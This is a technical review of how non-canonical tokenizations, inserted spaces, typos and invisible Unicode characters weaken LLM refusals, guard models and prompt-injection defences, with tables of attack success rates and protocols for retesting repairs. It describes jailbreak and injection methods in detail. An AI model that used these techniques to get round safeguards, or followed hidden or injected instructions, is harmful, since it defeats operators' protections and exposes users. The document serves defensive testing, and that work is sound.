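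All these models had been instruction-tuned. Models without this tuning responded to text split into single-character tokens with garbled answers containing invented spellings such as "haviin". To find out why, Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, before and after instruction tuning, a correctly spelled word in a non-canonical tokenization. Both versions could repeat the word in more than 90% of cases. When asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair made up of this word and a genuine misspelling, they scored 48% and 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers conclude that both versions recognise the word but treat the unusual encoding as a spelling mistake. The untuned model continues in the same faulty style, while the tuned one has learned to reply fluently to whatever it receives.

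### Differences between languages

English is a favourable case, because tokenizer vocabularies contain many English words. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran six benchmarks in 27 languages and sampled evenly from all tokenizations, including those that cross canonical boundaries. They measured the average loss relative to canonical performance:

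| Model | Random tokenization | Character by character |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost about twice as much as in the English study, although the tasks and the sampler also differed. The paper describes Qwen3-8B as the most robust of the three models, which is true for character-level input, but Gemma-3-12B lost slightly less under random tokenization. Within the Qwen3 family, the larger model lost less on a reading task, with a loss of 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 14.6% for the 4-billion one.

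Non-canonical encodings usually contain more tokens, so the extra length might explain the loss in accuracy. A follow-up test repeated a set of science questions with encodings at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy still fell in 23 of 24 languages, with an average loss of 2.8 points across all 24, so length cannot be the whole cause. The loss was 0.1 points in English, 4.5 in Basque and 7.8 in Hungarian, so a result for English is a poor guide to Hungarian.

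Some tokenizers allow few alternative encodings of text in certain languages. Qwen3's tokenizer splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only around ten possible tokenizations, compared with about 10⁶⁰ under Gemma-3's tokenizer. Many Armenian sentences have only one possible tokenization under Qwen3's tokenizer. If a model behaves consistently in such a language, it may be because it received nearly the same token ids every time.

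### Effects on refusals

Geh and colleagues first tested refusals using only randomly sampled encodings. They took one request for malicious software, drew 16 encodings at each distance from the canonical encoding, and generated 32 replies to each. The canonical encoding tended to produce the least harmful replies. On Llama3, harmfulness rose with distance and then fell, probably because the model gradually lost the meaning of the request. On OLMo2, it tended to keep rising. An attacker who can submit token ids may therefore succeed with random draws.

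In the main experiment, a local search chose the encodings. The researchers used three sets of harmful requests, called AdvBench (520 requests), Malicious (100) and MasterKey (45), with 32 replies to each request. They compared the chosen encodings with three attacks that change the text. GCG adds a computed suffix, AutoDAN adds text before and after the request, and FFA places the request in a fixed template. The table shows average StrongREJECT scores, which run from 0 (a refusal) to 1:

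| Model | Requests | Canonical | Chosen encoding | Best text-changing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | AdvBench | .023 | .275 | .073 (GCG) |
| Llama3 | Malicious | .176 | .517 | .311 (GCG) |
| Llama3 | MasterKey | .272 | .451 | .258 (GCG) |
| Gemma2 | AdvBench | .020 | .150 | .429 (AutoDAN) |
| Gemma2 | Malicious | .042 | .104 | .385 (GCG) |
| Gemma2 | MasterKey | .219 | .290 | .294 (AutoDAN) |
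| OLMo2 | AdvBench | .015 | .214 | .447 (FFA) |
| OLMo2 | Malicious | .036 | .238 | .513 (FFA) |
| OLMo2 | MasterKey | .231 | .370 | .438 (FFA) |

Changing the encoding raised the score in all nine rows. It beat the other attacks only on Llama3, and it was far weaker than GCG on Gemma2 with the Malicious set. These results support the claim that changing the encoding alone can weaken refusals, but not that it is generally the strongest attack.

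StrongREJECT gives partial credit, so a score of .275 does not mean that 27.5% of attempts succeeded. A separate measure is the share of replies to which an automatic judge gave its highest rating for harm. On AdvBench, that share rose from 1.1% to 23.7% for Llama3, from 0.6% to 6.1% for Gemma2 and from 0.3% to 10.8% for OLMo2.

Combining attacks had opposite effects on different models. On OLMo2 with AdvBench, AutoDAN scored .239 alone and .670 with the re-encoded request. On Llama3, the same combination scored .099, below the .275 for re-encoding alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama3's safety training had covered known jailbreak texts, so adding one made the model more likely to refuse. A tester should run each attack separately as well as in combination, because an attack that works alone can fail when combined with another.

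They also gave the re-encoded requests to two guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen text before or after the main model. LlamaGuard let through 3.3% of AdvBench requests in the canonical encoding and 16.2% in the chosen encoding. For ShieldGemma, the rate rose from 53.3% to 63.3%. The search had selected these encodings to affect the chat models, not the guards. The result applies to a guard that receives the attacker's token ids, because a guard that tokenizes the text itself would process the canonical encoding.

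### The injection study

Geh and colleagues tested prompt injection by adding an attacker's instruction to the end of an honest user's request. They kept the canonical tokenization of the user's part and used a local search to choose the encoding of the attacker's part. They combined 11 requests, such as a question about apple pie, with 8 forms of the instruction and 5 offensive phrases for the model to print, and generated 64 replies to each of the 440 combinations. An attack succeeded if the reply contained the phrase and no words from a list typical of refusals. Success rates were consistently higher with the chosen encodings than with canonical ones.

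Many of the 440 combinations are near-duplicates. One of the 11 requests appears twice, the 8 instructions are one sentence with different capitalization and separator lines, and the fifth phrase joins the other four. The study therefore gives good evidence about that one injected sentence but little about others. Its scoring is also strict in some respects about what counts as a successful attack. A model counted as having resisted if it printed the phrase with a letter censored, or if its reply contained an ordinary word from the refusal list, such as "legal".

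The higher success rates apply only when the attacker can add token ids to the user's message, which someone writing a web page can't do.

### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have published a replication of these safety results on models released in 2026. The closest recent work tests stored facts rather than refusals. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) edited or removed facts in five models and found that 38.6% of alternative tokenizations brought back the original answer. There too, changes made under canonical input failed under some other encodings.

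Stronger models perform better on unusual encodings, but this doesn't show how reliably they would refuse harmful requests encoded that way. A model that reads these encodings well may apply its safety training to them more consistently, but it may also give more competent answers when that training fails.

Steger and colleagues show how far random encodings can understate the worst case. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, using only canonical input. It answered 94% correctly in the canonical encoding, about 64% under random encodings, and 6.1% when a search picked encodings to cause errors. Questions about letters are probably more sensitive to token boundaries than most, so the gap may differ on other tasks. Still, a good average under random encodings is weak evidence that a model can withstand an attacker who chooses the encoding.

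### Who can choose the encoding

Besides a way to submit token ids, the local search needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Random sampling works without them.

| Situation | Can an outsider choose the encoding? |
|---|---|
| Web form or programming interface that accepts only text | No, the service's tokenizer decides |
| Web page, email or file that the application reads as text | No, for the same reason |
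| Downloaded model on the attacker's own computer | Yes |
| Service that accepts token ids from customers | Yes, unless it turns them back into text and encodes that again |
| Application that encodes text in pieces and joins the ids | Only at the joins |

A self-hosted model isn't exposed to this attack if outsiders can send it only text. The attack is easiest for people who run a downloaded model themselves, but as Baser and colleagues point out, they can also inspect and modify the model, so they could try to train its refusals away. The attack may matter more for a service that keeps its model private but accepts token ids, because the ids give customers an influence over the model that they would otherwise lack. Geh and colleagues note that some customers need this access for fine-tuning or for computing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text).

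The encoding in the last row of the table can arise by accident. If an application cuts a long page into pieces and a cut falls inside "cat", it encodes "ca" and "t" separately and joins the results, so the model receives 4, 3 instead of 6. An outsider who can predict the cuts has a little control over the encoding. Ghosh and Jyothi describe replacing or shortening a model's tokenizer after training as a common way to save memory or add languages. This can also give the model token sequences it has never seen for familiar words.

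A tester can check for both kinds of access with harmless text:

- **Submitted ids.** Look for any interface that accepts a list of numbers in place of a string, including internal ones. Submit a non-canonical encoding of a harmless word and record the ids that reach the model. In the toy example, if 4, 3 arrives as 6, the service has re-encoded it.
- **Joined pieces.** Send a long harmless text through the normal route, record the ids, and compare them with the ids for the whole text encoded at once with the model's original tokenizer. Any difference shows that the model is receiving non-canonical input.

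### Comparing behaviour across encodings

If outsiders can submit ids, or if the second check finds differences, the tester needs to know how the model behaves under other encodings. Ghosh and Jyothi call the ideal result tokenization invariance, meaning that the output depends on the text and not on how the tokenizer split it. The library's operator could test for it as follows:

1. Write two sets of prompts. The first has harmless questions with known answers, such as the opening hours on Saturday. The second has requests that the library's policy tells the assistant to decline, such as a question about which books another visitor has borrowed. Use invented records, so that a failure exposes nobody.
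2. For each prompt, draw perhaps 20 encodings at each of several distances, and add the character-by-character version. Change only the prompt, and leave the system message and the template's reserved tokens as they are.
3. Check that every encoding decodes to exactly the same text and contains no reserved tokens. Record its length.
4. Run all the encodings at the temperature that the application uses. Run the canonical version as many times as all the encodings at one distance together, so that a rare failure has the same chance to appear in both.
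5. For each distance, report the share of correct answers in the first set and the share of proper refusals in the second. List the results for each prompt too.
6. Repeat the test in every language that the application serves.

Results from the two sets should be interpreted together. If correct answers and refusals both become less frequent, the model may be losing the meaning of the text, and testers should check whether the non-refusals disclose anything. If the answers stay correct but refusals become less frequent, the model still understands the requests but applies the policy less often, which is the more serious finding.

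If 20 encodings produce no failure, the formula for zero successes shows that up to 14% of the encodings of that prompt at that distance could still produce one in a single run. A larger sample lowers this limit, but the limit always describes encodings drawn at random. If one encoding in a thousand makes the model break the policy, a tester with 20 samples will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker who can submit thousands of requests will probably find it. Operators who must accept token ids should therefore also have a specialist search for the worst encodings.

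## Testing small changes of spelling and spacing

A visitor to the library's website can't submit token ids, but can type "c at" instead of "cat". The toy tokenizer then produces 2, 0, 5 instead of 6. The text itself has changed, so both sequences are canonical. A person still reads "cat", but the model has to recognise the word from separate pieces. Outsiders can do this in any application that accepts text from them.

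Typed text can't produce every sequence of token ids, so a test tool that searches over token ids has to convert its result to text, tokenize that text again, and check that the ids match. The check has to include the whole conversation, because tokens can also merge where the attack text meets the rest of the prompt. Correcting such errors in *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for robustness research, raised the measured success rate of the same attack by up to 28% on some models. A tool with these errors can therefore make an application look safer than it is.

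### How many tokens a small edit changes

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) reports how many tokens an edit changes in five families of tokenizer. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. A typo can split one token into several. In the toy tokenizer, mistyping "cat" as "cct" replaces token 6 with 2, 2, 3, whereas deleting the word removes one token and leaves its neighbours unchanged.

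However, the effect of an edit depends on how much meaning is lost as well as how many tokens change. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that changed the same number of tokens, editing words shifted a model's representation of the sentence about three times as far as editing characters did.

To find out how much the tokenizer contributes, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 models with the same architecture and sources of training text but different tokenizers. Native speakers altered 40 simple questions, such as one about the capital of France, in five languages. If A is a model's accuracy on the original questions and A′ its accuracy on the altered ones, its loss is

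(A − A′) / A

Typos, spacing errors and similar noise in English caused an average loss of 0.15, where loss is the drop in score divided by the original score (a fall from 80% to 68%, for example). The average was 0.21 in the other languages. Letters in decorative Unicode styles caused an average loss of 0.53, but only 0.11 on the model whose tokenizer first converts such letters to plain ones. Increasing model size helped little. Models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained in the same way with the same tokenizer, had losses of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. These models had no safety training, so the results show how the changes affect understanding, not refusals.

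### The refusal signal and the reply

Li and colleagues studied refusals through the first token of the reply. They took a set R of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and a set A that typically open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". The measure is the difference between the highest scores in the two sets:

gap = max z(r) − max z(a), for r in R and a in A

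If the best refusal token scores 14 and the best compliance token scores 9, the gap is 5. At temperature 1, the refusal token is then about 150 times as likely to be sampled as the compliance token. A negative gap means the compliance token has the higher score.

The researchers ran 50 HarmBench requests on five model families. When the gap was positive, they counted the request as refused and used a search to choose where to insert spaces until the gap turned negative. An automatic judge then rated the replies from four of the families.

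| Model | Positive gap at first (of 50) | Gap reversed | Replies judged | Fully harmful | Partly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 41 (100%) | 41 | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 46 (92%) | 46 | 12 | 18 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 49 | 42 (86%) | 41 | 3 | 9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49 | 41 (84%) | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 39 (80%) | 39 | 10 | 12 |

The spaces reversed the signal on 80% to 100% of the refused requests, but only 48% of the judged replies contained any harmful material (see the section on measurement). Of all 189 requests that began with a positive gap on the four judged models, 42% ended in at least partial harm and 16% in full harm. Quoting the 80% to 100% as an attack success rate therefore overstates the result several times over. The judge counted a reply as harmless if it refused, gave only general information or answered a different question, which can happen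 when the model no longer understands the request.

A positive gap doesn't guarantee a refusal, even on unaltered text. Mistral-7B had a positive gap on all 50 requests, but in a separate check it refused only 52 of 100 unaltered HarmBench requests. So some of its 30 harmful or partly harmful replies may have been to requests it would have answered even without the added spaces.

The same check tested how well the gap separates refused requests from answered ones. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher gap 98% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 66% of the time on Qwen-2.5-7B. Guessing would give 50%. A tester with access to the scores can use the gap to find inputs to examine more closely, but has to count failures from the replies.

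The reversal rates also depend on the search, which needs the model's scores. When 20 randomly spaced versions of each request were used instead of the search, the rate on Qwen-3-4B fell from 86% to 29%, so ordinary spacing mistakes are much less dangerous than spacing chosen by the search.

### Many random changes

An attacker without the scores can still try many random changes and keep any that works. Hughes and colleagues described this approach in 2024 and called it best-of-N jailbreaking, where N is the number of attempts. Li and colleagues credit them and a 2023 paper with establishing that simple changes to characters can defeat safety training, and say their own work explains why.

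In their own runs, the attacker could try up to 200 altered versions of each of 200 HarmBench requests. An automatic judge found full or partial harm for 37% of the requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 35% on Mistral-7B, 14% on Gemma-3-4B, 8.5% on Qwen-3-4B and 8% on Qwen-2.5-7B. These rates are a better guide to the danger than the reversed signals because they are based on the models' replies, but they apply only to small open-weight models.

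Here too, the simple formula for repeated attempts overstates the danger, because some requests are much more vulnerable than others. One version of the attack altered a single important word. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it got a response without a recognisable refusal for 5.0% of requests after one attempt, 21.6% after ten and 40.9% after 200. The formula gives more than 99.9% for 200 attempts.

### Whether split words are the cause

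According to Li and colleagues, the attacks work because a small edit makes the tokenizer split the words that signal danger, and safety training contained only intact versions of those words. As a result, the model still understands the request but doesn't recognise it as one to refuse. They tested the parts of this explanation separately, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

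To test whether the effect depends on splitting the important words, the researchers tried eight kinds of Unicode change that add tokens next to these words without breaking them. These changes moved the gap by 0.48 on average, compared with 1.07 for inserted spaces. This supports the explanation that splitting matters, but the control still had nearly half the effect, and the researchers ran it only on Qwen-3-4B. Both shifts are small compared with the gap of 23 in the paper's worked example on that model. Inserted spaces are also far more familiar to the model than unusual Unicode characters, so splitting may not account for all of the difference between the two results.

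A larger experiment made about 520,000 single-letter replacements throughout the requests, in total across four models. Every replacement changed the tokens, but only 13% to 25% moved the gap by more than one point, depending on the model. The sensitive positions were mostly in words that a language model had independently labelled as important to safety. Changing the tokens is therefore not enough to disturb the signal, because the effect also depends on where the change is made.

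**Important words against neutral words.** The researchers next repeated the best-of-N attack but altered only one word per attempt, either a safety-related word or a neutral one. The table shows the share of requests that received a reply without typical refusal phrases within 200 attempts:

| Model | Safety-related word altered | Neutral word altered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 83.1% | 65.5% |
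| Mistral-7B | 74.3% | 58.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 34.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 30.4% | 12.1% |

Altering the safety-related word worked better on all six models by this measure. When an automatic judge looked for harmful content instead, the advantage remained on four models, disappeared on Mistral-7B and became a slight disadvantage on Qwen-2.5-72B. A confused reply contains no refusal phrase, so it counts as a success in the table. On Gemma-3-4B, the table's rate is 83%, while the judge found harm for only 14% of requests in the attack that could alter any word.

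The experiment also does not rule out a simpler explanation, that the model fails to refuse because it can no longer identify the altered word that made the request dangerous. Li and colleagues argue against this with a comprehension test on 20 split words, of which the models identified between 30% (Gemma-3-4B) and 60% (Qwen-2.5-7B). That is a substantial share, but most of the models missed more than half of the words.

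Tests that let the model reason before it answers give better support. On Qwen-3-4B, reasoning first reduced the number of successful attacks from 11 of 200 requests to 3, and the model often wrote out the damaged word correctly in its reasoning before refusing. In those cases it could recover the meaning but had not used it when it had to answer at once. The counts are small, and instructing models without built-in reasoning to analyse the request first had mixed results. On 50 altered requests, the refusal rate rose from 36% to 62% on Mistral-7B and fell from 70% to 64% on Llama-3.1-8B.

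**Before and after instruction tuning.** Rare token sequences might weaken a model's response even without any safety training. To address this, the researchers measured the gap on unaltered requests in three models before and after instruction tuning:

| Model | Average gap before tuning | Average gap after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +1.6 | +13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.8 | +15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +2.6 | +9.0 |

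Tuning creates most of the refusal signal, but the researchers didn't run the altered requests on the untuned models, so the comparison can't establish why the signal fails on split words. Part of the reason may still be that the pieces are rare.

Each layer of a model adds to the final scores, so the gap can be divided approximately among the layers. In all five families, the contributions toward refusal came mainly from the last 30% of layers. On Qwen-3-4B, four of the 36 layers contributed more than all the others. This division accounts for 65% to 87% of the gap and ignores interactions between layers.

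To test for cause, Li and colleagues ran an altered request, replaced the internal state at one layer with the state from the unaltered version, and measured how much of the gap this closed. Based on this experiment, the abstract places the damage in the last 30% of layers, but the detailed results don't match. The layer that restored the most was number 19 of 36 on Qwen-3-4B, 19 of 28 on Qwen-2.5-7B, 14 of 32 on Llama-3.1-8B and 9 of 32 on Mistral-7B. It was the last layer only on Gemma-3-4B. With 20 requests per model, the margins of error are about 20 percentage points. A more cautious interpretation is that the late layers produce the refusal signal, but the damage often begins earlier.

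### What safety training leaves out

Li and colleagues searched 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails) for digits in place of letters, inserted spaces and mixed capitals. They found no deliberately altered requests.

A scan can find nothing because its detectors miss altered texts, so the researchers also tested the detectors on texts they had altered themselves. The detectors found all the texts with digits and 99% of those with mixed capitals. For inserted spaces, they found every text with ten insertions but only 53% of those with six and 30% of those with three. The researchers consider this sufficient because the attacks that reliably reverse the signal use ten or more insertions. But their own worked example needed only eight, so the datasets could still contain some requests with only a few inserted spaces that the scan missed.

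The three datasets also only stand in for the tested models' safety data, which the developers don't publish in full. Some developers may have added altered requests of their own. Even if they didn't, that would not prove that the missing examples cause the failures. Retraining models on such examples, covered in the next section, is a more direct test.

All of this evidence comes from English requests in one benchmark. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, except for the 72-billion-parameter model in the single-word experiment. The results are a reason to include altered text when testing a larger or hosted model, but they do not provide an estimate of how often that model will fail.

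### Rare tokens and invisible characters

A test set with only typos and spaces would miss under-trained tokens, also called glitch tokens, which are in the vocabulary although the model hardly ever saw them during training. They can lead to invented or garbled replies. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) traces the problem to training the tokenizer separately from the model, often on a smaller dataset. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, analysed 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models, three of them commercial.

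A misspelling can expose a token of this kind. Suppose the letters "ca" always come before a "t" in the model's training text. The tokenizer then always produces "cat", and training never adjusts the input vector for "ca". A visitor who types "ca t" sends tokens 4, 0, 3, and the model has to use that untrained vector. *LiteToken* (2026) measured how similar disturbances affected answers to harmless questions. Scores fell only slightly on average, by 1.78% on Qwen-3-8B and 0.98% on Qwen-3-32B. *GlitchPatch* (2026) concerns a way to repair such tokens without changing the model.

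The other kind is the invisible character. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that don't appear on screen. The tokenizer still encodes them, so the model can receive text that a human reviewer doesn't see. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models follow instructions written in one range of these characters.

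*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) has a harmless design that testers can adapt. A visible question contains a hidden request to reply with a particular word, such as "VIOLET", and the tester searches the replies for that word. The experiment varied how much the system message explained about the hidden text, from nothing to the full rules for decoding it. The condition with no explanation is the relevant one for testing an application, because a real system message would not contain the rules. If the word appears when the rules are present, that mainly shows that the model can decode the text.

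Testers also need to confirm that the characters are invisible to the people who review the text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) displayed 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Only 130 left no visible trace in any of the three, and the paper warns that other programs may display even these differently. The library's operator should therefore look at the test page in the program its staff use to review pages, and keep the character numbers in the log.

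It helps to record the number of characters per token for every test item. *Broken-Token* (2025) uses this measure to detect disguised text. It is 3 for "cat" and about 1.3 for "c at". A low value means that the tokenizer has split the text into short pieces. This can happen without an attack, for example when the text is in a language that the vocabulary covers poorly.

### Testing a guard together with the model

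A guard model and the main model it protects often have different tokenizers. For example, the guard's tokenizer could apply its merges in a different order and split "cat" into "c" + "at", while the main model's tokenizer keeps the word as a single token. A spelling change can therefore affect one model much more than the other.

Tao and colleagues observed such differences among nine models that convert sentences into lists of numbers. Under random character errors, the performance that the models retained varied by 14.2% around the average, but by only 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups of models that shared a tokenizer. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) demonstrated that this affects security, because altered text can pass a guard in a form that the model behind it can still interpret.

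Reports conflict on whether a guard with a Unigram tokenizer avoids this problem. Schulz and colleagues tested nine classifiers, three for each type of tokenizer, and their attack failed against all three Unigram ones. The sample is small, and the type of tokenizer coincides with the model family, so either could explain the result. Their Unigram classifier for prompt injections also detected only 35.6% of the unaltered samples. They cite a report by Chester of a different attack that works on Unigram guards, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2, although the main model often can't fully understand the altered text. Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes that guard's tokenization step as hardened against split tokens and changed spacing. Neither the type of tokenizer nor a developer's description is a substitute for testing the guard itself.

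Testing the guard and the model separately can't show how often both fail on the same text. Suppose a tester has 200 altered texts, the guard misses 20 of them, and the model follows 40. If the two failed independently, about 4 texts would get past both. The true number could be anywhere from 0, if the model follows none of the texts the guard misses, to 20, if it follows them all. To find it, the tester has to send each text through both and count how many get past both.

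The same run should include harmless messages with ordinary mistakes, such as a question about "Satur day" opening hours, because a guard that blocks misspelt questions would turn away some of the library's real visitors.

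## Repairing what the tests find, and testing again

Repairing one of these faults usually leaves the others in place. Repeating only the test that failed is a weak check, because developers have by then adjusted the system to pass it. For each failure, the table gives a repair, the repair's main drawback, and a second test that would show if the repair had only appeared to work.

| Failure | Repair | Main cost | Retest |
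|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text becomes a control token | Encode untrusted text without reserved ids | Changes to the serving software | Token audit on every route, then a search for other spellings |
| Customers can submit unusual encodings | Decode the ids and encode the text again | Some differences between ids disappear | Compare the ids sent with the ids that reach the model |
| Model stops refusing misspelt requests | Retrain the model or add a guard model | Refusals of harmless requests, or a second model to run | Misspelt harmless requests |
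| Model obeys forged messages in tool results | Retrain the model, change how it receives roles, or add a detector | Training, or false alarms | Kinds of injection left out of the training |
| Injected text triggers a harmful action | Restrict what untrusted data can trigger | Some tasks become harder or impossible | Assume that the model is fooled and attempt the action |

### Encoding untrusted text safely

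Zhan and colleagues describe an encoder that tokenizes the trusted and untrusted parts of a prompt separately. For the untrusted part, it uses a copy of the tokenizer that keeps the text preparation and the merges but doesn't search for reserved tokens. The application then places the resulting ids between the template's own markers. The encoder also covers the tool tokens that the usual Hugging Face setting misses in about half of tokenizer configurations. On every model the researchers served, it produced no reserved ids, and its output decoded to exactly the original text.

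The separate encoder keeps every character. Deleting typed markers is a simpler repair, but it loses information, such as the examples in a web page that explains how chat templates work.

Removing the search isn't enough for a tokenizer such as Kimi-K2's, whose basic vocabulary includes five tool tokens that the merges can produce. Here the researchers use a diagram of all possible tokenizations, like the one for sampling encodings. They delete every arrow for a reserved token, then take the route with the fewest tokens. If "cat" were a reserved token in the toy vocabulary, the encoder would have to use two tokens, such as "ca" + "t". A route always remains because these tokenizers have a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, so they can spell any text byte by byte.

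The repair needs no training and barely lengthens the prompt. In 120 cases on each of two models, encoding the parts separately added at most one token when the text contained no split markers. The harder requirement is to keep track of which text is untrusted until the application calls the tokenizer. An earlier component loses this information if it joins everything into one string.

### An attacker who changes the spelling

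An application with this encoder will pass the token audit, but an attacker can stop using the real markers and look for substitutes. Zhan and colleagues first tried six respellings that they had fixed in advance. They then searched 115 to 133 candidates per model, chose the best on one set of cases and measured it on another:

| Model | Best attack without the defence | Defence, six fixed respellings | Defence, after a search |
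|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |

On Llama-3.1, a tester who stopped after the six respellings would credit the repair with a 45-point reduction, but after the search the reduction is only about 6 points. The encoder still worked as designed, since no reserved token reached the model. On three of the four models, the best substitute was an ordinary token whose input vector is close to the reserved token's, so the model responded to it similarly.

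The repair is still worth making because it is cheap and blocks the attack that needs no preparation. But 52.8% is not a fair estimate of the remaining risk on Llama-3.1, and even 92.2% comes from a search of little more than a hundred candidates. A retest against an adaptive attacker, with a harmless goal such as the "Howdy, partner!" greeting, could run as follows:

1. Give the tester the details of the defence, and state how many attempts the tester may make.
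2. Let the tester change the attack after each result, using one set of cases.
3. Measure the best attack on cases that played no part in the search. The best of a hundred candidates owes some of its score to luck, and fresh cases remove that advantage.
4. Run the same cases without the defence, and report both rates with the number of attempts.

If the search works on token ids, the tester also has to confirm that typed text can produce the successful sequence, as in the spelling tests. *AdversariaLLM* includes software for this check.

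### Re-encoding submitted ids

A service that accepts token ids can remove the customer's choice of encoding by decoding the ids and tokenizing the text again. Geh and colleagues call this a complete solution if every id decodes to a different string. Most deployed models don't meet that condition.

Suppose the toy vocabulary had an extra id 8 that also decodes to "cat". If a customer sends 8, the model receives 6, and the text is the same either way. Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 pairs of ids that decode to the same string in Gemma2, 121,995 in OLMo2 and 309,862 in Llama3. The larger totals don't show that more ordinary text is affected, because the number of pairs grows quickly when many ids share one string. A single group of 500 such ids would account for 124,750 pairs.

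Losing this information affects honest customers who need exact ids, and a service that accepts only strings removes their token-level access altogether. The loss doesn't help attackers, because they can no longer choose ids either.

When a service re-encodes a conversation, it should run only the content of each message through the safe encoder and add the template's reserved tokens itself. If it runs the whole conversation through the safe encoder, a genuine marker 7 becomes 3, 1, 2, and the model loses the boundary between messages. If it uses a careless encoder, a customer's 3, 1, 2 becomes the marker 7. A retest should submit all three kinds of sequence (an unusual split, a duplicate id and the spelling of a marker) and record what reaches the model.

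When an application can't avoid unusual encodings, for instance because somebody has shortened the tokenizer's vocabulary, training can make the model more tolerant of them. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned their 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 questions about letters in words, each encoded in ten random ways. With enough random splitting during training, accuracy stayed almost constant under random encodings, with no loss on canonical input and no extra computation when the model runs. Models trained with a sampler that favours some encodings did markedly worse against a search for the worst-case encoding than models trained on evenly drawn ones.

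A version that requires no training puts solved examples in unusual encodings into the prompt. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ten such examples raised accuracy on the letter questions under unusual encodings from 72.3% to 80.7%, but the gains on everyday tasks were small. All these results concern correct answers, so an operator who needs the model to keep refusing certain requests has to measure refusals separately.

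### Retraining on misspelt requests

The simplest repair for misspelt requests is to correct the text before the model reads it. When Li and colleagues tried this, it restored refusals in 60% to 100% of cases where the requests had mixed capitals or digits in place of letters. It restored none on four of the five model families when the requests had spaces inside words. A program can turn digits back into letters by rule, but there is no equally simple rule for deciding which spaces are mistakes.

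The researchers then tested whether training could supply what the public safety datasets lack. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model a request and the reply it should give, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows it two replies and trains it to favour one. In half of the settings, they rewrote 50% of the harmful training requests with the same kinds of misspelling that the attack uses. The experiment had 68 combinations of settings and produced 55 trained models. For every model, training adjusted only a small set of added weights.

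The table shows the version that the researchers selected for each model and method. The first figure in each cell is the share of 200 harmful requests on which the attack succeeded within 200 attempts. The second is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model refused.

| Model | Before retraining | Preference training | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% / 7.2% | 35.5% / 7.2% | 29.5% / 8.4% |
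| Mistral-7B | 35.0% / 11.2% | 28.0% / 10.8% | 30.5% / 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% / 4.4% | 7.5% / 3.6% | 9.0% / 6.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% / 8.0% | 11.0% / 8.0% | 7.5% / 13.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% / 6.0% | 18.0% / 5.6% | 1.5% / 66.8% |

Preference training seemed to help Mistral-7B, where attack success fell by 7 points. The researchers repeated that training with four random starting points and fewer examples. Attack success averaged 26% but ranged from 20% to 37%, and one of the four models did worse than the model without this training. Repeats on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B showed no reliable improvement, and the researchers had too few training examples to draw a conclusion about the other two families. Anyone who retrains a model this way should test the exact version they will deploy, since repeating the same training may produce a model that behaves differently.

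Supervised training on misspelt requests lowered attack success on three model families (Llama, Mistral and Gemma), but largely by making the models refuse more of everything. The retrained Gemma model stopped nearly all the attacks but also refused two thirds of the harmless requests. In the table, the retrained Llama model has 7.5 points less attack success and hardly any more refusals, but the researchers treat differences of less than 10 points as within the uncertainty of their automatic judges. At a larger training scale, the Llama model also became more likely to refuse requests in general, as the other two had.

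To detect this kind of false repair, Li and colleagues propose a paired test. They take harmful and harmless requests that the model initially leans towards refusing, and use the search for inserted spaces to try to reverse the refusal signal. A selective repair should make the signal harder to reverse on harmful requests but about as easy to reverse as before on harmless ones. On Gemma, the share of reversals fell from 100% to 6% for harmful requests and from 100% to 13% for harmless ones. On Mistral, it fell from 94% to 22% for harmful requests and from 96% to 4% for harmless ones. None of the 14 preference-trained models in this comparison showed such a fall on both kinds of request. The researchers call the test a candidate that others still have to validate.

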